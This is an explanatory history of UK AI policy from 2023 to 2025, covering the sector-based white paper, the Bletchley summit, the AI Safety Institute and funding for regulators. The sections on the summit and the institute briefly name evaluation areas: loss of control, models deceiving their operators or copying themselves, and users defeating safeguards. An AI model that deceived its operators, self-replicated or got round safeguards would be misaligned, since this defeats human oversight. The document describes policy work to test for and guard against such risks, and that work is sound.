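# UK AI policy since 2023: regulation by sector and the focus on frontier AI

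## March 2023: the white paper leaves AI to existing regulators

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, Conservative and Labour governments have both tried to combine two policies. The first, set out in a plan of March 2023, leaves AI to the regulators that already oversee medicines, finance, data protection and other matters, each within its own field. The second, which began that autumn, addresses the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Ministers hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park and founded an institute to test such models. By December 2026, Parliament had still passed no general law binding the companies that develop them.

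Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published its plan on 29 March 2023 in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (UK Government, 2023), and took comments until 21 June. In Britain, a white paper sets out proposed government policy, often before the government drafts a bill, and has no legal force.

### Regulators and kinds of AI

Some British regulators oversee a single field. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medicines and medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms. Others enforce one body of law wherever it applies. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law. The term "sector regulator", used broadly, covers both kinds. Much activity falls only under the second kind, because some businesses,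 such as clothes shops, have no general regulator for their industry.

AI also comes in several kinds. Predictive AI scores, ranks or classifies people or events, such as when a bank's software rates a loan applicant. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. Developers train foundation models on very large amounts of data, and others can adapt these models to many tasks. One example is GPT-4, which powered the chatbot ChatGPT in 2023. The kinds overlap, since a company can use a foundation model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. In that case, the firm that built the model is its developer, and the company that uses it in a product is a deployer.

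*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of leaving AI to existing regulators back to 2018, when the government agreed with a House of Lords committee that blanket rules for AI would be inappropriate. A July 2022 policy paper proposed non-statutory principles for regulators to apply. More than 130 people and organisations responded, and many asked for stronger central coordination.

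### How the framework was to work

The UK Government described AI by two characteristics that make it hard to fit into existing law, adaptivity and autonomy, and gave no legal definition. AI systems are adaptive in that they infer patterns from training data, often ones people cannot see, so it may be hard to explain a given result. Some systems are also autonomous, making decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. An automated triage service in health care has both characteristics. It infers likely conditions from medical records and recommends treatment, sometimes directly to the patient, who may not know whom to hold liable if the advice is wrong. Because the government planned no rules specific to AI, it could use a loose description and let each regulator refine it.

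In section 3.2.2 of the white paper, headed "Regulating the use – not the technology", the government declined to assign rules or risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. It argued that a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothing retailer should not face the same regulation as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Even in critical infrastructure, some uses of AI, such as spotting superficial scratches on machinery, could be low-risk. Regulators were also to consider the benefits that would be lost by not using AI. The European Union was then drafting an AI Act with binding requirements for different types of system, and Roberts and colleagues thought Britain was unlikely to pass a comparable law.

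Regulators would judge each use against five principles, which the government adapted from those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably throughout its life, and those responsible should keep assessing its risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when and how an organisation uses AI, and enough about its decisions to enforce their rights.
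- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be clear lines of responsibility for a system from its design to its use.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest an outcome that harms them.

The UK Government would issue the principles without legislation, so they would not be legally binding, and regulators would apply them with their existing powers and resources. Ministers feared that rigid statutory requirements would hold back innovation and leave them slow to respond when the technology changed. They expected to introduce a legal duty later, when parliamentary time allowed, requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would have to show that it had considered the principles, but could then decide that its field needed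 no action on some of them. The government also left itself the option of dropping the duty if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked.

The government also did not want a new AI regulator, because it thought a cross-sector body would cause confusion and conflict with the existing expert regulators. Instead, teams inside government would at first carry out "central functions". They would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones, and check whether regulators were applying the principles coherently and without needless harm to innovation. They would also support a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators help firms with new products before they reach the market. The principles were due to reach regulators within six months, but a draft risk register was due only after a year or more.

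### The recruitment firm

The UK Government illustrated the scheme with a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose services include a tool that shortlists candidates from their application forms. The tool is an ordinary kind of predictive AI, with a familiar risk of discriminating against groups that employers have rarely hired for certain jobs. If the developer trained it on old hiring decisions, it may have learned to copy them.

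Two bodies of law already applied. The Equality Act 2010, which the EHRC enforces, forbids discrimination in hiring and employment on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability. Data protection law, which the ICO enforces, requires organisations to process personal data fairly. In 2023, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection statute, also barred fully automated decisions with "legal or similarly significant" effects on a person, with a few exceptions. Parliament relaxed that rule in 2025. Under the new framework, the government would encourage the EHRC and the ICO to write joint guidance with the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, which polices recruitment agencies. The guidance could cover what the company should disclose, how it should vet its suppliers, how it might detect and reduce bias, and what route it should offer candidates who object. The company could also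 use technical standards, including an international one on bias in AI systems.

The government headed this case study "What the principles mean for businesses in practice", and the principles do less for a candidate whom the tool rejects. She could ask the company for the personal data it holds on her, complain to the ICO, or sue over a breach of data protection law. If she believes that her race or sex counted against her, she could bring a discrimination claim before an employment tribunal. She could already do all of this before the white paper, and the government stated that its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress "at this stage". She would have no AI regulator or ombudsman to turn to, and no claim in court for a breach of the five principles. Equality law would not help her if the tool had marked her down for an arbitrary reason unrelated to a protected characteristic.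 Article 22 would not be much use either if a recruiter had looked over the results and made a real choice. To pursue any of these routes, she would first have to find out that a tool had rejected her.

### Foundation models

A regulator can at least tell what a shortlisting tool does and who is using it, but foundation models fit the framework badly. In case study 3.9, on large language models (foundation models that work mainly with text), the UK Government accepted that they were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. It added that a defect in one such model could quickly affect every product that others had adapted from it.

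The government's general rule was that legal responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to identify, assess and reduce the risk, but it saw problems in applying this. Holding businesses liable when they merely use AI could discourage firms from adopting it, while placing too much responsibility on the developers of foundation models, which third parties might use in all sorts of contexts, "would hamper innovation". The government therefore left the liability rules unchanged for the time being and looked to audits, testing and technical standards to manage risk along the supply chain. Regulators could still issue guidance to developers and deployers of language models, but the government concluded that specific regulatory action on foundation models would be "premature".

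The white paper did raise the possibility of one measure aimed at the models themselves, which was statutory reporting for models over a certain size. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which a government can monitor more easily than data or talent. The government's consultation therefore included a question on whether measuring compute could help to govern foundation models. The measure is hard to square with the heading of section 3.2.2, since reporting would depend on how much compute went into a model, regardless of how the model was later used. The government added that the measure might become less useful if development became more open-source.

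In Box 3.2 of the white paper, the government put the central risk function in charge of monitoring "high impact but low probability" risks, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI that could match people across most intellectual work) and biosecurity risks from AI. When ministers turned a few months later to "frontier AI", their term for the most capable general-purpose models, they were expanding this task, which had been a small one in March 2023. The government also noted in the box that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk, and it described its new Foundation Model Taskforce as a way to build British capability and benefit from the technology.

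### The case for the approach

Industry broadly liked the plan. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *CIPL Response to the DSIT Consultation on the Policy Paper* (2023), from a policy centre at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, commended the government for a clear and proportionate framework built on principles. Businesses had told the UK Government that their problem was the existing patchwork of regulation, in which several regulators might make conflicting demands of one product, and that small firms could least afford the cost. These businesses preferred to start with non-statutory measures. In the UK Government's press release for the launch, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, ministers promised that the plan would "turbocharge growth" in an industry already worth £3.7 billion to the economy.

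Roberts and colleagues gave better reasons than convenience for leaving AI to existing regulators. They argued that the risks of AI depend on context, so a system making high-risk medical decisions needs scrutiny that would be unnecessary in supply chain logistics. They also argued that guidance can be updated faster than legislation. The College of Policing had already told forces in England and Wales how to use live facial recognition within existing law, while the EU was having to revise its draft act to cover language models and would find such changes much harder once the act had passed. The FCA's sandbox, launched in 2015, had been copied around the world. But they cautioned that guidance protects people only as well as the legislation behind it.

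The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, was also supportive. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), it welcomed the government's recognition that foundation models might need different regulation from sector-specific applications, which is support for an exception to the sector-based approach more than for the approach itself.

### Criticism and the government's answers

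Critics first pointed to gaps between regulators' remits. The fullest account is *Regulating AI in the UK*, published in July 2023 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. It listed areas where no regulator had clear overall charge: recruitment and employment (which includes the white paper's recruitment firm), much of education and policing, benefits administration and tax fraud detection inside central government, and unregulated private business such as retail.

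The institute commissioned the law firm AWO to assess what this meant for people in three invented cases. In one, a lender uses AI to analyse biometric data in a mortgage application. The borrower would struggle to discover the harm, but the FCA has strong enforcement powers and the financial ombudsman settles complaints for free. In another, an employer uses AI to manage shifts. AWO thought it unlikely that the ICO or the EHRC would prevent the harm, and impractical for the worker to enforce what rights they had. In the third, a chatbot advises benefits claimants. AWO thought harm even less likely to be prevented there, though claimants could go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. These are lawyers' judgements on hypothetical cases, and AWO assumed that a data protection bill would pass, but it lapsed in 2024. The difference between finance and the workplace does not depend on that bill, however,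 and a rejected job applicant would rely on the same two overstretched regulators as the shift worker.

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed piloting an AI ombudsman to help people like these. The UK Government had offered less. It expected regulators to clarify existing routes to redress, and it asked respondents whether those routes were adequate.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar at the University of Bristol, was most worried about the state's own use of AI. In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* (2023), he complained that the government was unwilling to protect citizens from its own actions, and asked why it had not already closed gaps it admitted existed. He had some evidence that public bodies could not be left to manage their own use of AI. In *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, he discussed workshops that a forum of four regulators had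 held with 23 sellers and buyers of algorithmic systems, which showed that some buyers did not understand what they were buying. He acknowledged that the sample was small.

To the charge of gaps in general, the UK Government had a reply ready. The central risk function would look for risks that fell outside every remit, and Parliament could then widen a regulator's powers or pass a targeted law. It gave self-driving vehicles as an example of a problem that regulators could not solve alone and on which government had stepped in. This is a reasonable way to find gaps. It came with no commitment to close any of them, and Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues (2023), in *What are the main shortcomings of the 'pro-innovation approach to AI regulation'*, objected that the government had not even mapped the regulators' present remits and powers. (Sanchez-Graells was one of the five Bristol academics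 behind that response, so the two are not independent voices.)

Critics also complained that regulators lacked powers and skills. Each regulator works under its own statute, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a regulator might have to set aside any principle that seemed to conflict with its legal duties. Some regulators had told the government much the same. Others lack the means to inspect AI systems. Education regulators, for example, cannot compel organisations to publish or hand over particular data. Roberts and colleagues noted that the white paper brought regulators no new powers or funding, although an Alan Turing Institute study that the government had commissioned had found "significant readiness gaps". Sanchez-Graells called it AI regulation "on a shoestring". For comparison, the Ada Lovelace Institute put annual spending on regulation in fields such as civil nuclear power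 and aviation at tens of millions of pounds or more. The government admitted that many regulators had capability gaps and suggested a shared pool of experts.

Several critics, including Roberts and colleagues and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2023), wanted the principles put into law immediately. The Minderoo Centre also asked for mandatory risk assessments. The government's answer was that it might later require regulators to consider the principles. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that this duty would achieve much by itself, since a regulator might meet it with minimal evidence of having considered them. It recommended that regulators also report their progress to Parliament against set measures.

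These critics also suspected the government's motives. Charlesworth and colleagues called the approach "innovation first" and feared that ministers would put pressure on regulators, because central government would judge the regime partly by whether it hindered innovation. Roberts and colleagues cited the government's data protection bill, which would have given the ICO a duty towards growth and innovation and required government approval for its codes of practice. They also noted that a new unit for policing the largest technology companies had been waiting for its legal powers since 2021. Parliament has since granted those powers, in 2024. The UK Government maintained that the central functions would support regulators without undermining their independence, and that growth itself depends on regulation, because people who do not trust AI will not use it. Roberts and colleagues agreed that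 trust matters but argued that weak checks allow scandals, which destroy it.

Critics thought the sector-based approach was least adequate for foundation models. Roberts and colleagues expected regulators to interpret the principles differently, which would lead businesses to seek the most lenient route, and doubted that even a well-funded central team could coordinate so many bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute explained that most regulators encounter a technology at the point in the supply chain where somebody sells or uses it, so the deployer may bear the consequences of a fault that only the developer could have prevented. It called for mandatory reporting by developers and for powers to impose requirements before a model reaches the market. It also thought that people worried about present harms, such as biased hiring, and people worried about human extinction had a common interest that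 their quarrel was hiding, since both needed regulators who could look "upstream" at developers.

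## April to November 2023: the government turns to frontier AI

The government's policy on the most capable models grew out of a taskforce set up mainly to help Britain build and adopt AI. Ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023 and gave it £100 million on 24 April. The UK government's press release on the funding, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, is mostly about growth. The taskforce was to invest in infrastructure for foundation models and in AI for public services, so that Britain would have "sovereign" capabilities, and the first pilots were due within six months. Safety was part of its job from the start, but largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they distrusted.

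By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangers. The taskforce's original work on British capability and public services stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

### From adoption to safety

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Sunak still presented the white paper as Britain's response to fast-moving technology.

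TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a livelier account of the meeting, based on two unnamed people with knowledge of it. In this account, after some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his guests by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to promise the government access to new models before release. The question about the declaration is hard to reconcile with the dates. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 June, placed the declaration in the previous week, after the meeting. Sunak may have known of the declaration early, or the informants may have confused two conversations.

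The June press release announced a summit on AI safety for the autumn. Days later Sunak told a London technology conference that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. Officials had not yet worked out what this meant. TIME reported that they first asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused to hand over the weights, which were their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request after finding that they could run their tests through a chat interface, and in return the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests.

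The taskforce changed over the summer under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, and on 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told Parliament in the UK government's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name reflected its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Sunak announced AISI on 26 October, and the taskforce became AISI on 2 November, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park.

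### What ministers said had changed their minds

Sunak gave his reasons in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered at the Royal Society a week before the summit. He argued that losing control of AI would have grave consequences, and that leaders had to act when many of the largest AI companies were themselves warning of the risk. He acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, and told the public not to lose sleep over it. He also objected that only the companies racing to build the models were testing them, and said that only governments could properly assess threats to national security.

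Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, put more weight on timing. He told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that training GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million, and that he expected the models of 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times that investment. He said that more spending made models more capable, but that even the developers could not tell in advance what a model would be able to do. Companies would then, by default, release it to a very wide range of people.

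The IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns* reports an earlier television interview in which Clifford called even the short-term risks "pretty scary" and mentioned biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Newspapers turned this into a warning that AI could kill many people within two years. Clifford replied that the headlines did not reflect his views.

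ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as "in a state of panic" after the extinction statement. This is a guess about their mood, but the government did cite the statement when it announced the summit. National standing also played some part in the government's turn to frontier AI, since ministers boasted in the same announcement that leaving the European Union let Britain act faster.

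Sunak still chose "not to rush to regulate", partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The Institute for Government, a think tank, noted the contrast between the government's extensive work abroad on future risks and its light regulation at home. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed Sunak's premise in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), arguing that the prime minister had ignored years of research on how AI works and on how to reduce its social and ethical risks.

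### The summit's scope

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) set out what the summit would cover. It defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the best models available at the time across many kinds of task. In late 2023 this mainly meant the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Under this definition, a model can stop counting as frontier AI when better ones become available.

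The government focused on two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse includes a criminal or terrorist using AI to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. Loss of control covers advanced systems that might act against the values and intentions of the people meant to control them. The government also included narrow AI, meaning systems designed for one or a few tasks, if it had dangerous capabilities, because officials could not be sure how general the riskiest future systems would be.

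Misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation went elsewhere. The UK government did not deny that these were serious, or that frontier models could cause them. It thought that existing international processes and each country's domestic policy could deal with them best, and for Britain it pointed to the work announced in the white paper. The two approaches were therefore meant to fit together, and they differed on almost every point:

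| | White paper | Bletchley summit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of concern | A use of AI in its context | A highly capable model, whatever its later use |
| Point of action | Mostly deployment | Development, especially before release |
| Who acts | Existing regulators | Developers, AISI and other governments |
| Main risks | Discrimination, unsafe products, decisions people cannot explain or contest | Misuse and loss of control |
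| Tools | Existing law, guidance and non-binding principles | Voluntary testing, research and international statements |

The white paper covered both predictive and generative AI, so that distinction does not separate its approach from the focus on frontier AI. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published before the summit, left out DALL·E 3, which generates images, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, because neither could perform a wide enough variety of tasks. However, it did discuss a version of AlphaFold in relation to biological weapons, since a general model might make such specialised tools easier to use, and so more dangerous. It also included a section on societal harms, which warned of bias in recruitment.

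The white paper's example of a tool that shortlists job applicants illustrates this division. A tool trained only on application forms and old hiring decisions would fall outside the summit's scope on both counts, because it is narrow AI and its main danger is discrimination. If the developer instead adapted GPT-4, the underlying model would be in scope, and testers would check whether it could help someone plan a cyberattack. The equality and data protection regulators would still oversee the hiring tool, and a good result on the cyberattack test would not show whether that tool marks women down.

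But testers can also look for bias in the model itself. AISI researchers did so in a demonstration at the summit, which Clifford described to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. When they gave a language model cues that the person asking for advice was working class, its advice became less ambitious. Companies might carry such a fault into many products, and a regulator that examines only the finished product may find it hard to trace. Clifford told the MPs he considered bias a safety risk, a broader view of safety than the summit's official scope.

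### What came out of Bletchley

Clifford listed the summit's results for the committee six days after it ended. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which he called the first shared statement on what frontier AI is and what risks it poses. The declaration mentions societal harms as well as catastrophic ones. He conceded that the signatories had to keep it general, and that it is not a treaty and creates no formal obligations. The countries also agreed to produce a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio and loosely inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

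The agreement on testing was more practical. Nine companies undertook to work with the governments of the G7, Singapore, South Korea and Australia on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Seven of the companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The other two were the French company Mistral and one of Elon Musk's companies. Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that Sunak had given few details. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the deal was not binding and that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

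AISI received its first remit in a paper that ministers presented to Parliament, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It had three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out research on AI safety, and to share information with other governments, companies and the public. Its evaluations would begin with four subjects:

- Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons.
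- Societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation and effects on democracy.
- The security of systems, including how easily users can defeat their safeguards.
- Loss of control, for example whether a system can deceive its operators or copy itself without help.

The AI Safety Institute grew out of worries about catastrophe, but its remit also included AI's societal impacts. The UK government expected some of the research on these impacts to happen after deployment, using incident reports and data on how people used the systems. It also suggested that the institute might help set up a way for the public to report harms. A few months later, the institute appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead this research.

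The remit gave AISI no power over companies. AISI was not a regulator, would not certify any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Its tests depended on access that companies chose to give. Ministers planned to keep funding it each year at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided AISI could show it still needed the money.

### Criticism of the summit

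Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter to Sunak that called the summit a missed opportunity. They complained that he had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI while including large technology companies. They argued that people were already losing jobs or being refused loans because of algorithms, and that the government was preoccupied with remote risks. On 1 November, some of the civil society representatives who did attend issued their own communique asking governments to regulate against present harms.

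The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the definitions of "frontier AI" and "AI safety". There was no agreed way to measure whether a model counted as "frontier", and the institute wanted "AI safety" to mean protection from all the harms AI causes. The government partly agreed, and officials admitted in AISI's founding paper that the term "frontier AI" was contested. Their own definition of AI safety was broad enough to include psychological and economic harm to individuals, but they chose a narrow agenda for the summit.

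Some critics went further and argued that the companies had shaped the agenda, since talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from what their products do now. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Sunak cited the developers' own warnings as a reason to act, and he met three of their chief executives two weeks before he announced the summit. The dispute over model weights showed that the government depended on the companies' goodwill for access, but not that they had chosen the subject. Independent academics such as Bengio had raised the same dangers. Companies also have no obvious reason to lobby for testing before release, which can delay a product.

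MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made a more damaging criticism at the hearing on 8 November. If ministers were leaving bias to regulators under the white paper, those regulators needed to be ready for it. Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, said the government's standard for disclosing algorithms in the public sector was voluntary, had produced only six reports and did not appear in the white paper. He asked whether AISI would give regulators technical guidance, as the Americans planned for their own institute. Emran Mian, DSIT's senior official for digital technologies, answered that it was slightly too early to say. Another member, Tracey Crouch, asked why the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme of legislation, had left out the narrow AI bill that the committee had recommended. Mian replied that officials had not yet seen evidence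 that regulators lacked powers. His answers suggested that the government had put its new effort into safety testing and expected existing arrangements to cope with everything else.

### The case for the summit

Defenders of the summit had a good argument for treating frontier models separately. A British regulator can deal with a biased recruitment tool in Britain, but no national regulator can manage alone the risk that a developer in California releases a dangerous model to the whole world. The UK government had argued in September that such risks cross borders. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) compared AI with the internet, whose designers gave little thought to security, and expressed the hope that Bletchley would help to avoid the same mistake.

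Ministers also defended the short agenda and the guest list of around 100 as necessary for a focused discussion. Bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were already working on other harms. The short agenda may also have made it easier to include China. In Schneider's interview *Matt Clifford*, Clifford recalled being surprised that people he met in China described the risks in much the same terms as Western writers on AI safety. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* gave the summit a favourable verdict.

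China's signature on the declaration supports this argument, but only for the less demanding part of the summit. China also joined the work on the scientific report, while the session on testing was limited to "like-minded" countries. Clifford explained the limit by saying that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets and that their governments did not cooperate on security.

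Clifford and Mian rejected the contrast between long-term and short-term risks. Clifford said that more powerful models were due within a year, and that the summit had held sessions on bias, electoral interference and misinformation. Mian thought that reporters had "massively oversold" the split between civil society groups worried about the present and companies worried about extinction.

### Did talk of extinction distract people?

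Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, later tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be. The third experiment included all three measures.

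Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the third experiment, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about as serious.

The second experiment gave one hint of distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment, which is evidence against it. However, only the second experiment included British participants, so Hoes and Gilardi did not repeat their test in Britain.

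The experiments measured how members of the public answered questions after reading a few headlines, but the open letter complained about ministers, who have limited time and money and can neglect a problem while voters still worry about it. The record supports the critics a little more on this point. The taskforce had £100 million, while the white paper had brought regulators no new funding, though nobody knows whether regulators would otherwise have received the money. The timetable is more direct evidence. Camrose told Parliament in September that DSIT had set up the white paper's central risk function, but that the government would delay its response to more than 400 submissions on the white paper until it could take account of the summit.

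## 2024 and 2025: the government tries to combine the two approaches

On 6 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the UK Government published its delayed response to the white paper consultation (CP 1019). Ministers kept the sector-based approach for most AI but argued that Britain would eventually need binding duties on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Both policies would use the white paper's five principles, which existing regulators would apply to uses of AI and the new duties would require developers to follow.

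### The argument for duties on developers

The government distinguished three types of advanced AI. "Highly capable general-purpose AI" meant what the summit had called frontier AI. Highly capable narrow AI matches or exceeds the most advanced models in one field, such as biology. AI agents complete long tasks in many steps and may use the internet, a coding environment or a narrow model. The proposed duties concerned general-purpose models, because the government thought that these carried some of the greatest potential risk and that their developers had the least clear legal responsibilities. Narrow models were more likely to fall within a regulator's remit, though ministers kept open the option of placing duties on their developers too.

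General-purpose models are hard to regulate under a context-based framework. The government had already accepted two reasons for this in the white paper. No single regulator oversees the models, and one flaw can spread to many products, such as a health service's software and a recruitment tool. The government now added that many regulators struggle to enforce the law against developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made much the same argument in July 2023. The Competition and Markets Authority was one exception, having found that competition and consumer law applied to developers as well as deployers.

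The UK Government illustrated the problem with a new version of the white paper's recruitment example. Ms Smith, a fictional applicant, asks why an accountancy firm has rejected her. The firm bought its shortlisting tool from a British supplier, which had built it on a foreign company's foundation model, and the training data included biased employment records. She brings a discrimination claim, and the investigation finds that the tool discriminates. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would usually be liable. The supplier would be liable only in limited circumstances, such as when it had acted as the firm's agent, and the foreign developer might not be liable at all.

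New duties on developers could cover risk management, corporate governance and the disclosure of training data. They could also require developers to act against misuse and unfair bias, before or after training. Ministers were considering stronger measures too, including licences for models and permits before sale.

The government proposed to decide which models to cover by using thresholds that combined the compute used in training with the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. These thresholds would change as the technology advanced. Half of the respondents to the consultation considered compute an inadequate measure, and some wanted to judge models by their capabilities and applications instead. The government agreed that compute was imperfect and preferred to use capabilities where it could. But some controls might have to apply before a model exists, when testers cannot yet measure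 its capabilities but a regulator can at least use the developer's compute as a guide.

Ministers still declined to legislate, for much the same reasons as in 2023. They would do so only if existing safeguards had become inadequate, existing legal powers were insufficient, and they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures. They would also need a targeted measure that reduced risk significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition. They set no date or measurable test for these conditions. In the same document they conceded that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, that commercial incentives might not match the public good, and that voluntary agreements would be much harder to manage if more firms entered the market. They promised an update on the new duties by the end of 2024, but lost office in July.

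### What the regulators did

Alongside its response, the UK Government issued initial guidance on how regulators might apply the principles. It had also written to 14 regulators, asking each to publish its approach to AI by 30 April 2024. Each was to describe the risks in its field, what it was doing about them, whether it had the skills it needed, and its plans for the next year. The government promised to review regulators' powers and remits for gaps. Ministers made the standard for disclosing algorithms compulsory for government departments, which addressed part of Greg Clark's complaint at the November hearing.

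The regulators started from very different positions. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can have an unsafe medical device removed from the market, and serious breaches can lead to prosecution. In its April strategy, it planned to move many AI products out of the lowest risk class for medical devices, so they would face closer checks before sale. That spring it also opened a sandbox for AI devices, the AI Airlock.

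The ICO considered the white paper's principles largely the same as those already in data protection law. It then applied that law to recruitment tools, and in November 2024 it reported on voluntary audits of companies that developed or supplied them. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations. The sector-based approach worked here roughly as the white paper had intended, and it reached the makers of the tools as well as the employers. The audits did less for people the tools had already rejected, who gained no new route to redress.

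The EHRC also made recruitment one of its priorities for AI, but it had little money for the work. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, later told a parliamentary committee that resources were the greatest hurdle. Computer Weekly reported that the commission's budget had been frozen at £17.1 million. The commission enforces the main law against discrimination by AI, so its lack of money matters more than it would for a regulator with only a marginal interest in AI.

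Most respondents to the consultation thought that the proposed duty to have due regard to the principles would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates, although nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more resources to carry it out. About a third wanted further legal measures, often wider investigatory powers for regulators. The UK Government still expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, and said that the regulators' April plans would inform its decision. By the end of 2025, under a different government, Parliament had still not enacted it.

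### Ten million pounds for regulators

The response included £10 million for regulators to develop tools and expertise in AI. The white paper had suggested a shared pool of experts, which most respondents supported, but regulators told the government they needed skills specific to their own fields. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, defended the money in evidence to Parliament as support for regulators "not just with words but with actions". Tarran (2024), in *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities*, asked whether the money would satisfy critics who thought ministers had been "too slow" to equip regulators.

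Ministers also advertised a package of "over £100 million", which is easy to confuse with the money for AISI. The package included £80 million for nine research hubs and the regulators' £10 million. PoliticsHome reported that the £100 million came from existing funding.

AISI was funded separately, first from the taskforce's £100 million of April 2023 and then from the yearly funding that ministers had planned until the end of the decade. The regulators' £10 million was for a single programme, due to start in 2024. A ratio of ten to one would be misleading, because the sums cover different periods and regulators have other income, including the fees that financial firms pay to the Financial Conduct Authority. The difference is still large. AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has put its research grants alone at more than £15 million, which exceeds the whole programme for regulators'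 AI skills.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made this complaint in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024. According to Tech Monitor, the committee endorsed the sector-based approach but called the £10 million "clearly insufficient". *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, from the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the MPs' calculation that an equal share for each of the 14 regulators, about £714,000, would equal roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in the UK. A regulator needs enough specialists to question the evidence of the companies it oversees, and £714,000 would not employ many for long. It does not need to match those companies' turnover, so the comparison with Microsoft is effective mainly as rhetoric.

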